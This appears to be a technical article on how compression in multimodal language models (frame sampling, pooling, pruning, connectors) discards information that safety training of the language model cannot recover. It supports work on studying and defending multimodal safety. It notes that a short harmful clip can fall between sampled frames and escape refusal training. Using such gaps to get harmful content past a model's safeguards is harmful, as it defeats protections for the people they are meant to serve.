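# How compression before the language model limits what safety training can reach

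## How images, video and sound become tokens

Multimodal language models accept images, video or sound along with text. Each contains a language model that processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Long sequences take a lot of computation, so nearly all of these systems shorten the input before it reaches the language model.

A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. Many video models keep 16 of them, evenly spaced, or one every eight seconds. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, point out that a four-second harmful clip can fit entirely between two of those frames. The language model then receives nothing from a clip that a person watching the video would see clearly.

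Suppose the developer has trained this model, carefully and at length, to warn viewers about violence. One argument that this training would not help has three premises: compression discards information that matters for safety, no training of the language model can recover that information, and safety training changes only the language model. If all three are true, there are failures that no amount of safety training can fix. But the premises may hold only partly, or only for some inputs and systems.

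The difference between lost and unused information matters a lot. Information is lost if no method could recover it from the tokens, and unused if it can be recovered but has no effect on the answer. The clip that fell between two frames is lost. If a kept frame had shown the violence and the summary had still left it out, the information might only be unused, and more training might well fix that.

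### From file to answer

The usual system has four stages. The first is preprocessing, which is ordinary code that runs before any large neural network. It picks frames from a video, resizes images and cuts a sound recording into short pieces.

The encoder then turns those pieces into vectors. An image encoder produces one vector for each small square patch of the image, mixing in information from the other patches. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers still use in experiments. The model takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, which gives a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 vectors.

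The connector, which many papers call the "projector", then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. It is usually a much smaller network, and some connectors also reduce the number of vectors. The language model, called the backbone, receives the resulting tokens together with the user's text and writes the answer.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole system as one composition of functions:

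VLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image, ψ is the encoder, CONN is the connector, and φ(σ) is the user's text as vectors. FLAT joins the two sequences end to end, and LM is the backbone. The image x appears only once, in CONN(ψ(x)), so the backbone receives no other information about the image except what the user writes about it.

Sound follows the same route. In the models that *OmniPack* (2026) covers, video and audio each pass through their own encoder and connector, then enter a shared backbone. *Flamingo* (2022), an early vision-language model, also reduces the number of image vectors first, but it then feeds them into the backbone through extra attention layers instead of placing them in the text sequence.

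### The kinds of compression

Frame sampling keeps some frames of a video and drops the rest. According to Cao and colleagues, most video models take a fixed number of frames, such as 8, 16 or 32, so the gaps between them grow with the length of the video. Taking 16 frames from an hour of footage means keeping about one every four minutes. Flamingo instead took one frame per second, so longer videos produced more frames.

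Resizing an image to be smaller reduces the number of patches it yields, just as downsampling audio reduces the number of vectors per second.

Pooling replaces a block of neighbouring vectors with a single vector, often their average. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token represents 16 patches. Pooling can also work across time. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an encoder that processes up to four consecutive frames together and then averages them patch by patch, so a video four times as long fits in the same space.

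Merging also combines several vectors into one, using one of two techniques. A patch merger joins neighbouring vectors and passes them through a small trained network, while other methods group similar tokens. A resampler instead uses a fixed number of trained query vectors. Each query gathers information from the whole image, and the number of queries sets the number of tokens.

Pruning scores the tokens and deletes those with low scores. The retention rate r is the share of tokens kept, so out of N tokens the system keeps K = round(r·N). *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) tests a pruning method that cuts LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens to 192, 128 or 64. On a video model with eight frames of 256 tokens each, the method keeps 17 tokens per frame.

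Uniform frame sampling, resizing and averaging are fixed rules that do the same thing to every input until someone edits the code or a setting. Patch mergers, resamplers and the downsampling layers inside audio encoders have learned weights, so training can change what they keep if it reaches them. The encoder that feeds the averaging step is also learned and could in principle arrange its vectors so that important details survive the average, but nothing learned comes before uniform frame sampling.

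Pruning keeps the top-scoring tokens, which is a fixed rule, but the scores typically come from a trained network. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that prune tokens inside the backbone, scoring each one by the average attention it receives from the words of the user's prompt. Training the backbone could therefore change which tokens are kept, which makes these methods an awkward case for the argument that compression before the language model limits what safety training can reach.

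Some of the shortening can happen inside the encoder, before the connector. MiniCPM-V 4.6, a small open model, merges patches four to one after the sixth layer of its encoder and again after the last. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) reports that this reduces 1,024 patches to 64 tokens.

### Why systems compress at all

The backbone relies on self-attention, in which each token exchanges information with the others. The computation this requires grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples it. Zhang and colleagues put the visual share of the input at around 80% in common tasks. If 80 of 100 tokens are visual and compression keeps a quarter of those, the sequence shrinks to 40 tokens and attention requires 16% as much computation.

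There is also a hard limit on length. If a system samples N frames, spends P tokens on each and adds L tokens of text, then the total has to fit the backbone's input limit B:

N·P + L ≤ B

Cao and colleagues use the 8,192-token limit of an early GPT-4 as their example. A video of sixteen frames at 576 tokens each takes 9,216 tokens, which exceeds the limit even without any text from the user. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of tokens reduces a frame to 144 tokens and the video to 2,304. The developer can then use the freed tokens for more frames or for more detail per frame, but using more for one leaves fewer for the other.

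Limits on sequence length are much higher now. The Kimi Team trained K2.5 on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. Developers still set token budgets far below what their models could take, because each token adds computing time and expense. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) gets at most about 11,000 tokens for a video and 3,000 for an image, although its encoder supports larger images. *Script* (2025) describes a video model that samples 64 frames and encodes each into 729 vectors. The resulting 46,656 vectors are reduced to 10,816 visual tokens. Developers of many current systems could therefore raise the budget if they accepted the extra time and expense.

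### Three connectors compared

Li and colleagues studied three open models whose connectors process the same 576 vectors very differently. Each size below is the number of vectors times their length.

| Model | From the encoder | To the backbone | Type of connector | Connector weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | Two-layer network, one patch at a time | 21 million |
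| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | Merger of four neighbouring patches | 45 million |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | Resampler with 64 queries | 743 million |

LLaVA's connector translates each vector separately and leaves their number alone.

In Qwen2.5-VL, preprocessing first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, the width of two patches. The connector then joins the four patch vectors in each 2 × 2 block end to end and passes them through a two-layer network that outputs one token, as Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) finds the same 2 × 2 merger in the later Qwen3-VL, and *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) describes a move towards merging nine patches at a time.

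Idefics2 compresses the most. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports a reduction from 729 vectors to 64 in the developers' own setup, and average benchmark scores rose by 8.5 points when they added the resampler. Doubling the tokens to 128 brought no gain. This is decent evidence that much of an encoder's output is redundant for ordinary tasks. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the average covers general questions about images, reading text, outside knowledge and captioning, and a good average can hide the loss of a small but dangerous detail. Feeding the model four crops as well as the full image, 320 tokens in total, helped most on tasks that involved reading text, so 64 tokens were apparently too few for small print.

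Token counts also overstate the compression a little, because the backbone's tokens are longer vectors than the encoder's. Qwen2.5-VL passes on a quarter as many vectors as its encoder produces, but 70% as many individual numbers. Idefics2 passes on 40% as many numbers, and LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many as it takes in. These figures show how much room there is for information, not how much information is passed on.

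### A 2026 example: Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains in unusual detail how a family of current open models turns images into tokens. The user or developer picks a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image. Most of the models use patches 16 pixels wide and average each 3 × 3 block of patch vectors into one token, so each token covers 48 × 48 pixels. Preprocessing scales the image to fit the budget, roughly preserving its proportions, and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 pixels.

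With a budget of 280 tokens, that procedure shrinks a photograph of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 1,056 × 576 pixels, which become 22 × 12 = 264 tokens. With a budget of 70, it shrinks the photograph to 528 × 288 pixels, which become 66 tokens.

The effect of using fewer image tokens depends on the task. When Google DeepMind cut the image token budget from 1,120 to 280, the 31B model (31 billion weights) fell from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. It fell from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, a test of questions about posters full of small text and figures.

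Each video frame gets fewer tokens than a still image. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, the contributor lucianommartins proposed a higher default for still images in the 4.5B model but left video at 70 tokens per frame. At that rate, the 16 frames of the two-minute video use at most 1,120 tokens in total, which is the largest budget for a single photograph.

The 12B model has no separate encoder. A single trained projection turns each 48 × 48 square of raw pixels into a token. Each square has 6,912 colour values, and each token has 3,840 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026). Sound gets one token for every 40 milliseconds, with no downsampling, so two minutes of sound take 3,000 tokens, far more than the pictures.

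### Safety training and frozen weights

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Safety training is fine-tuning, done after the main training, meant to make a model refuse, warn or adapt when a request or situation is harmful.

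The simplest form of safety training uses supervised examples. Developers collect requests, with images where relevant, and pair each with a good answer, such as a refusal or a warning. Training then makes that answer more probable, token by token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *Visual Instruction Tuning* to train the original LLaVA on 158,000 examples that taught general helpfulness rather than safety.

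In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers to the same request is better, and training shifts the model towards that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often combine the two by fitting the scoring system to human preferences and then training the model to score well on it. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) cites LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA trained on human feedback so that it would invent fewer details about images.

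Reinforcement learning can also train a model to use information it has been ignoring. The Kimi Team found that K2.5 sometimes ignored images after a round of training on text-only examples. They then rewarded correct answers on tasks that required the image, and K2.5's scores on visual tests rose.

Developers can freeze part of a network during training, so that it still runs but its weights don't change. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the connector, then trained the connector and backbone together. Developers make different choices even in general training, before any safety training. Google DeepMind froze Gemma 4's encoders during pre-training, while the Kimi Team trained encoder and backbone together. If preprocessing, encoder and connector all stay fixed during safety training, a given video produces exactly the same tokens afterwards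 as before.

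## Why training the language model cannot restore lost information

The argument about safety training has three premises, and only the second, that no training of the backbone can recover lost information, is mathematical. The other two depend on experiments, which can show whether a given system discards anything that matters for safety, and on the developer, who chooses which weights safety training changes. The simplest case of the second premise has a one-line proof.

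### Two inputs, one set of tokens

Let T be all the processing of an input before the backbone: frame sampling, resizing, the encoder, the connector and any pruning. T(x) is the list of tokens that input x produces. Let q be the user's text and θ the backbone's weights. The backbone gives each possible answer y the probability p_θ(y | T(x), q).

Two different inputs x and x′ collide if T(x) = T(x′). Then, for every answer y and every choice of weights θ,

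p_θ(y | T(x), q) = p_θ(y | T(x′), q)

Both sides are the same function with the same arguments, so they are equal. The equation still holds if safety training replaces θ with any other weights, if the backbone is larger, or if it reasons for longer before it answers. The two answers may differ in wording, since models usually generate text partly at random, but a refusal is exactly as probable for x as for x′.

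Collisions are easy to construct. In the two-minute video sampled at 16 frames, replacing four seconds between two kept frames with footage of an assault leaves the 16 frames, and therefore the tokens, unchanged. Averaging also causes collisions. Four pixels with brightness 0, 100, 100 and 0 have the same average as four pixels that each have brightness 50.

*Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (Lin, Parker et al., 2026) states the result for compressed images, with the condition that T(x) must include everything that depends on the image and reaches the backbone, such as positions, masks and stored intermediate results. A system that nominally passes on a single token may also pass on information about the image through these.

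They also give a small example of what training the compressor could do. The input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the compressor passes on one number, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The user always asks for x₂. If the compressor's weights are a = (1, 0), the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give z = 0, and no backbone can tell them apart. If a = (0, 1), z equals x₂, which is the answer. The compressed signal is one number in both cases. So the impossibility applies only to training the parts of the model that come after the compressor. Training the compressor can preserve a fact it used to discard, although in this example questions about x₁ would now fail.

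### Where the idea comes from

Machine learning researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. Most work on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network, had looked at tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for large changes that leave the output unchanged. They defined the pre-image of an input x at a layer as the set of all inputs that produce the same activations there as x, and named subsampling as one reason that set can contain more than x.

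To find such inputs, they built a classifier that could run backwards. Its first 1,000 outputs were the scores for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and the remaining outputs were not used for classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's error rate, 29.5%, was close to those of ordinary classifiers of the time. A version of the attack that matched the scores approximately also worked on one of those ordinary classifiers.

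But that network lost nothing before its final step, and the numbers it ignored still held the content of the picture. On an artificial task, telling two spheres apart by their radius, a second classifier trained on the ignored numbers did not have the weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed the weakness to the usual training objective, which does not push a network to use more than a few highly predictive features, and proposed a different objective. Training can fix this kind of failure, even though it looks the same from the outside as a collision caused by a dropped frame.

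Later work built "model metamers", synthetic inputs whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a natural image or sound. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which Feather and colleagues asked people to identify metamers. People could make some sense of images matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers resembled noise, and people identified them at close to chance. The same happened with spoken words. Deep layers therefore respond almost identically to some inputs that seem completely different to a person. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce metamers that people recognise more easily.

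### A thousand inputs, ten of them harmful

Suppose 1,000 inputs, 10 of them harmful, all produce the same tokens. The model should refuse those 10 and help with the other 990. Since it cannot tell them apart, it refuses every input in the group with the same probability p.

| Policy | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse none (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
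| Refuse 1% at random | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Refuse half at random | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Refuse all (p = 1) | 0 | 990 | 990 |

On average the model fulfils 10(1 − p) harmful requests and refuses 990p harmless ones. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfils, is 1 − p, and its rate of needless refusal is p, so the two always add up to 100%. Safety training can only change p for this group. A model that received the full inputs could in principle make no errors.

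The best p depends on how bad each error is. If fulfilling a harmful request is C times as bad as a needless refusal, the total harm is 10C(1 − p) + 990p. This is linear in p, so it is lowest when the model refuses every request if C is above 99, and none if C is below 99. Refusing at random never does better than both of these policies. For a request that could help someone cause mass casualties, C is surely far above 99, so refusing the whole group is the right policy, even though 990 people who asked for something harmless are refused too.

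Training can still greatly improve accuracy by teaching the model to respond differently to different groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 inputs shares a different set of tokens, and 900 of these inputs are harmful. A model that answers everything makes 910 errors across the two groups. A trained model can answer the first group and refuse the second, which leaves 10 + 100 = 110 errors, or 94.5% accuracy. Lin and colleagues give the general ceiling, which is the number of inputs with the most common correct answer in each group of colliding inputs, summed over all groups and divided by the total number of inputs. In this example, the ceiling is (990 + 900) / 2,000, also 94.5%. A safety score can therefore rise steeply during training while the 10 harmful requests in the first group still get through.

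### When the tokens give a partial clue

Tokens usually reveal something about whether an input is harmful, just not everything. Three classic results cover this more general situation.

The first is the data processing inequality. Let Y be the fact that matters, such as whether the input is harmful, X the input, T its tokens and Ŷ the model's answer. They form a chain, Y → X → T → Ŷ, in which each step depends only on the one before. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. For any such chain,

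I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can preserve or destroy information about Y, but cannot create it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the chain of inequalities step by step for language models. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) applies the result to encoders for several kinds of input, and notes that an encoder loses no information about Y only if its output is a "sufficient statistic" for Y, meaning that it keeps everything in the input that is relevant to Y. An encoder can meet that condition and still discard most of the picture. The 64 tokens of a compressed photograph may be sufficient to answer "Is there a gun?" but useless for "What is the phone number on the sign?", so whether information has been lost depends on the question.

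The inequality still holds when the backbone uses general knowledge. If it identifies a film from one frame and correctly predicts that a stabbing comes next, the frame contained information about the stabbing, and training supplied the knowledge needed to interpret it.

Fano's inequality converts missing information into errors. Let H(Y|T) be the uncertainty about Y that remains once the tokens are known, m the number of values Y can take, and e the probability of a wrong answer. With h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

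H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(m − 1)

If a lot of uncertainty remains, the error rate e must be large. For a choice between harmful and harmless, m is 2 and the last term is zero. In the group of 1,000 inputs, the remaining uncertainty is h(0.01), about 0.081 bits, so the error rate is at least 1%. The model achieves this minimum by refusing nothing, so every harmful request succeeds despite the low error rate.

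The bound can also be loose. Suppose a model has to identify a digit on a medicine label. If the tokens leave all ten digits equally likely, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of 90%, which is the true minimum. If the tokens reveal only whether the digit is odd or even, the best possible guess is still wrong 80% of the time, but the inequality gives a minimum of only 42%. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) applies the same inequality to text, with a separate term for the part of a speaker's meaning that only the context could supply.

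The third result comes from the statistician David Blackwell and concerns decisions. An "experiment", in this theory, is anything that produces a signal depending on an unknown state of the world. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared experiments by the losses a decision maker could achieve with them: A is more informative than B if, in every decision problem, A allows any expected loss that B allows. Write each experiment as a table giving the probability of each signal in each state. B is a garbling of A if there is a table of probabilities Γ, which turns A's signals into B's without regard to the state, such that

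B = ΓA

In Kosenko's (2021) modern statement of the theorem, such a Γ exists exactly when every decision maker who maximises expected utility does at least as well with A as with B. That is, V(B, u) ≤ V(A, u) for every u, where V(A, u) is the best expected utility achievable with A under preferences u.

Compression is a garbling of the input, because its output depends only on the pixels or sound and not on any separate information about whether they are harmful. So an ideal decision maker can never do better with the compressed input than with the original, however it weighs missed harms against needless refusals. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that for a choice between two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which are shown in the middle columns of the table above.

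Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of encodings unranked. For example, given sixteen blurry frames and four sharp ones, neither set is a garbling of the other. The blurry frames are better for catching brief events, and the sharp ones are better for reading small print. A larger token budget is guaranteed to be at least as good only if one can compute the smaller set of tokens from the larger.

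All three results are about the best possible use of the tokens. Real backbones fall short of that, so compression can improve a model's answers, as adding a resampler did for Idefics2. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) found that removing 71% of the variation in one model's image tokens, along directions in which text hardly varies, reduced the model's prediction loss by 11.1%. The removed variation contained information, but the backbone had never learned to use it, and it interfered with the model's predictions.

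### Near-collisions

Exact collisions are certain when code deletes frames, and resizing makes them unavoidable too. For example, Gemma 4 shrinks the photograph from 1,920 × 1,080 to 1,056 × 576 pixels. If each pixel has three colours with 256 levels each, there are 256^4,396,032 times as many possible large pictures as small ones, so enormous numbers of large pictures must shrink to the same small one. Nearly all of these large pictures are meaningless static, though, so the count does not show that dangerous collisions are common.

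The encoder probably rarely gives two realistic pictures exactly the same tokens, because tokens are long lists of continuous numbers and a change to the picture will usually shift some of them slightly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for text. For almost all possible weights, two different prompts never produce the same final internal vector in a standard language model, and ordinary training preserves this property. They found no identical vectors in billions of tests on six models, and reconstructed exact prompts from the models' internal vectors.

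This is good evidence that backbones preserve differences between the text prompts they receive, but it doesn't show that the stages before the backbone preserve differences between their inputs. *QuoVLA* (2026) extends the theorem to images by assuming that different images produce different tokens, which is what is in doubt. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory, can create collisions.

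The typical problem is that T(x) and T(x′) are very close but not equal. Lin and colleagues warn that closeness alone does not establish a collision or a minimum error rate. A backbone can in principle magnify any difference, but in practice limited precision, noise and scarce training data make this difficult.

Limited numerical precision is probably the least of these problems. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) considers a model that cannot distinguish vectors closer than ε. If its m tokens have d numbers each and a length of at most r, the model can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs. For 64 tokens of 4,096 numbers, with r = 1 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 201^262,144, far more than the number of photographs people will ever take. But *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that particular pairs can still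 merge, because the final vectors of some distinct sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, until rounding makes them identical. Recognition also breaks down long before the theoretical limit is reached. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes phase transitions in how well models read text from images as the amount of text grows and the number of tokens stays fixed.

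Noise matters more. Cameras, lighting and video encoding shift the tokens a little every time, and a harmful detail may shift them by less than that. Let D be the total variation distance between the tokens of harmful inputs and those of harmless ones, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every backbone,

(refusal rate on harmful inputs) − (refusal rate on harmless inputs) ≤ D

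In an exact collision, D = 0. If D is 0.1, a model that refuses 90% of the harmful inputs must also refuse at least 80% of the harmless ones. With 10 harmful inputs and 990 harmless ones, a model that refuses 9 of the harmful inputs must also refuse at least 792 of the harmless ones.

Even when D is large, the model still has to learn which difference matters. The 144 tokens that Qwen2.5-VL makes from a 336 × 336 image contain 516,096 numbers. With that many numbers and only 1,000 training images, even a linear rule can usually fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the model has found the harmful detail.

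Low reconstruction scores are weak evidence that an encoder destroyed information, because the information may still be present but hard to extract. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct drone photographs of power-line equipment from models' internal vectors. On a score that stays near zero for shuffled tokens, two models without encoders reached 0.31 and 0.65. Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, scored 0.02 after pooling and 0.001 before it. Qwen3-VL computes the pooled vectors from the earlier ones, so by the data processing inequality the earlier ones contain at least as much information about the photograph. Their lower score must therefore come from the reconstruction method or from chance.

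### Other sources, and asking for another look

The impossibility result assumes that the backbone gets no other information about the input, which is often false. A gunshot on the soundtrack, a line of subtitles or the user's question can reveal what happened between two frames, and safety training can teach the model to use that information. Suppose the subtitles mention violence in 8 of the 10 harmful videos and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. A model that refuses whenever the subtitles mention violence would fulfil 2 harmful requests and refuse 20 harmless ones. With the visual tokens alone, it would have to refuse 792 harmless requests to fulfil only 2 harmful ones.

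However, text may help least where the encoder has lost the most information. Many image encoders, including LLaVA's, were trained to match images to captions. *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning* (2026) proves that a bottleneck trained only to align two kinds of input retains only what they have in common. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such training can force an encoder to discard information found in only one of them. Real encoders do not meet these idealised conditions exactly, but if they behave similarly, they will tend to drop details that people rarely put into words, and subtitles will seldom mention those details either.

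A model can also behave well without recovering the lost information. It can warn that it received only one frame every eight seconds and cannot rule out violence in between. If the system allows it, it can also request more frames or a closer crop. Training the backbone alone could teach a model to do both. Lin and colleagues class re-encoding at higher resolution as adding evidence, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the model still can't single out the 10 harmful inputs for a second look, so it must request one for all 1,000 or risk handling some of the 10 without one. Requesting one every time is worthwhile if fulfilling a harmful request is more than 100 times as bad as taking a second look, assuming the second look settles the matter.

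### Four cases

A harmful detail that has no effect on the answer can therefore be in one of four situations, which call for different remedies.

| Case | What the tokens contain | Can training the backbone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Nothing that reveals the detail | No, except by changing how the model acts when it cannot tell |
| Hard to extract | A trace that is too faint, noisy or rare to learn from the available examples | Perhaps, with much more data |
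| Unused | The detail, in a form that some practical method can recover | Yes, if the training rewards using it |
| Reweighted | The detail, but with its influence changed by the removal of other tokens | Often, and sometimes a correction without training is enough |

Billa provides a clear example of unused information. Ultravox, a speech model, had to choose which of six emotions a speaker was expressing. It was right 17.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the backbone's final internal vectors, identified the emotion 55.7% of the time. Billa then fine-tuned only the backbone on the emotion task, and its accuracy on new recordings rose to 61.8%. The encoder and connector had not changed, so the tokens must have contained the information from the start. Billa defines an "accessibility gap" as the information present in the tokens minus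 the information that the backbone's fixed way of scoring answers can extract:

Δ = I(Z; S) − GMI(S)

Z stands for the tokens, S for the attribute, and GMI for generalized mutual information, the most information about S that this scoring method can extract from the tokens. Fine-tuning can shrink the gap by raising GMI, but it cannot raise I(Z; S) while the tokens stay fixed.

Safety failures can have a similar cause. *MMAligner* (2026) reports evidence that the refusal mechanism a model learns from text remains active when images are present, but that harmful inputs with images fall on the non-refusal side of its boundary. In such cases, the model can already refuse, so a correction inside the backbone may be enough.

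Reweighting happens because attention is a fixed total that all tokens share. Suppose 100 image tokens together get half of the attention and the text gets the other half. If the system deletes 90 image tokens and the remaining 10 keep their old weights, the image's share falls from 50% to 9%. The detail may be in one of the surviving tokens and still have too little influence to affect the answer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, separate this effect from the loss of information. If σ is the image's share of attention before pruning and σ′ its share afterwards, the change in an attention head's output is

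σ(v_kept − v_image) + (σ′ − σ)(v_kept − v_text)

v_image, v_kept and v_text are the attention-weighted averages of what the head reads from all the image tokens, from the surviving image tokens and from the text. The first term comes from the deleted content, and the second comes from attention shifting towards the text.

They measured the shift in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 9.9% of the image tokens kept. In the middle layers, the image's share of attention fell to between 51% and 64% of its original value with every method of choosing tokens, even random selection. To compensate, they multiplied the attention weight of each surviving token by N/k, the original number of tokens divided by the number kept. Without any retraining, this raised the accuracy of existing pruning methods by up to 24 points on tasks that involve locating an object in a picture. The correction leaves the first term of the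 formula unchanged, so a detail that was only in the deleted tokens stays lost.

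## How to tell lost information from unused information

A model may overlook a knife in a photograph because the tokens contain no information about the knife or because the backbone doesn't use that information. Researchers can't tell which from the wrong answer alone, but they have four main ways to find out. They train probes on the model's internal vectors, reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the tokens, compare which images lie close together before and after the connector, or fine-tune the backbone to see whether the skill appears. All four are much better at proving that information is present than that it is gone.

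### What a probe can prove

A researcher trains a probe by passing labelled images through the model, recording the vectors at some stage and fitting a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher tests the probe on new images. Some probes need no training. For example, a researcher can test whether the vectors distinguish the parts of a dog by taking the patch on the left ear in one photograph and checking which of four marked patches in another photograph has the most similar vector.

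For a probe on the tokens, as for a backbone, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed D, the total variation distance between the tokens of the two kinds of image. If a probe detects 90% of the knives in new images and raises a false alarm on 10% of images without one, then D is at least 0.8, apart from sampling error, and some backbone could do equally well. If the probe only guesses, we learn only that D is at least 0, which is true of any tokens.

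A probe can fail even when the tokens fully determine the answer. Suppose two tokens each hold one bit and the question is whether the bits match. A linear probe, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, cannot get all four combinations right, but a slightly larger network can. Researchers also often average an image's vectors before probing them, which can erase information about where things were in the image.

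A probe's success needs checking too. A probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training examples, so researchers train it again on shuffled labels, where it should do badly. The probe may also be detecting kitchens instead of knives, so they test it on pairs of images that differ only in the knife.

The source of the vectors also matters. A successful probe on the encoder's output doesn't show whether the tokens that remain after pooling or pruning still contain the information. A successful probe deep inside the backbone does show that the tokens contained it, provided the probed vectors depend only on the image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath et al., 2025) points out that they usually do, because the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones.

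Researchers probed LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, on tasks such as matching object parts between two photographs. The vectors entering the backbone scored 36.9%, while the best vectors inside it scored 46.1%. The backbone cannot have added information about the photographs, so its layers must have made the existing information easier to read, and the lower score must understate what the input vectors contained.

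### Measuring what the connector changes

Li and colleagues tried to directly measure how much information the connector loses in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They used six datasets: SEED-Bench and VQAv2, which contain questions about images; VizWiz Grounding VQA, which contains questions about photographs taken by blind or low-vision people; COCO and Flickr30k, for captioning; and CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species.

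Their first test compares neighbours. For each image x, they averaged its vectors into one and listed the k most similar images in the dataset, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the connector's. The overlap is

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

where N_before and N_after are the two lists. If two of three neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of their neighbours, and the highest overlap for any model was 61.6%, for LLaVA with k = 100. Li and colleagues summarise the change as a divergence of 40–60%. Qwen2.5-VL changed far more and lost nearly 90% of its neighbours.

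A point's nearest neighbour can change without any loss of information. Take three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second point is nearest to the first. If a connector multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second point moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 recovers the original points.

Qwen2.5-VL seems to be a real example. Li and colleagues searched the bird photographs for images similar to a given one and measured recall at 5, the share of searches with the right species among the first five results.

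| Model | Straight-line distance: before → after connector | Inner product: before → after connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% → 17.2% | 24.8% → 20.5% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% → 25.3% | 31.0% → 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% → 26.4% | 24.2% → 26.7% |

The model with the most disrupted neighbours was the only one whose search results improved. The connector can't have added information about the birds, so it must have made existing information easier to use. Li and colleagues suggest the reason is that Qwen2.5-VL's developers kept training its encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. The last column shows that the improvement depends on how the vectors are compared. With the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, the encoder's vectors already reached 24.2%. Most of the jump from 11.7% therefore came from using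 a distance measure that suited those vectors badly.

High overlap would not show that the connector kept small details either. When 576 patch vectors are averaged into one, a knife that changes a single patch alters only one vector, which has 1/576 of the weight. The connector could therefore discard the knife without changing any of the image's nearest neighbours.

The second test is reconstruction. Li and colleagues trained a separate network f to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, and measured its error at each patch (i, j):

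L(x, i, j) = ‖ψ(x)ᵢⱼ − f(CONN(ψ(x)))ᵢⱼ‖²

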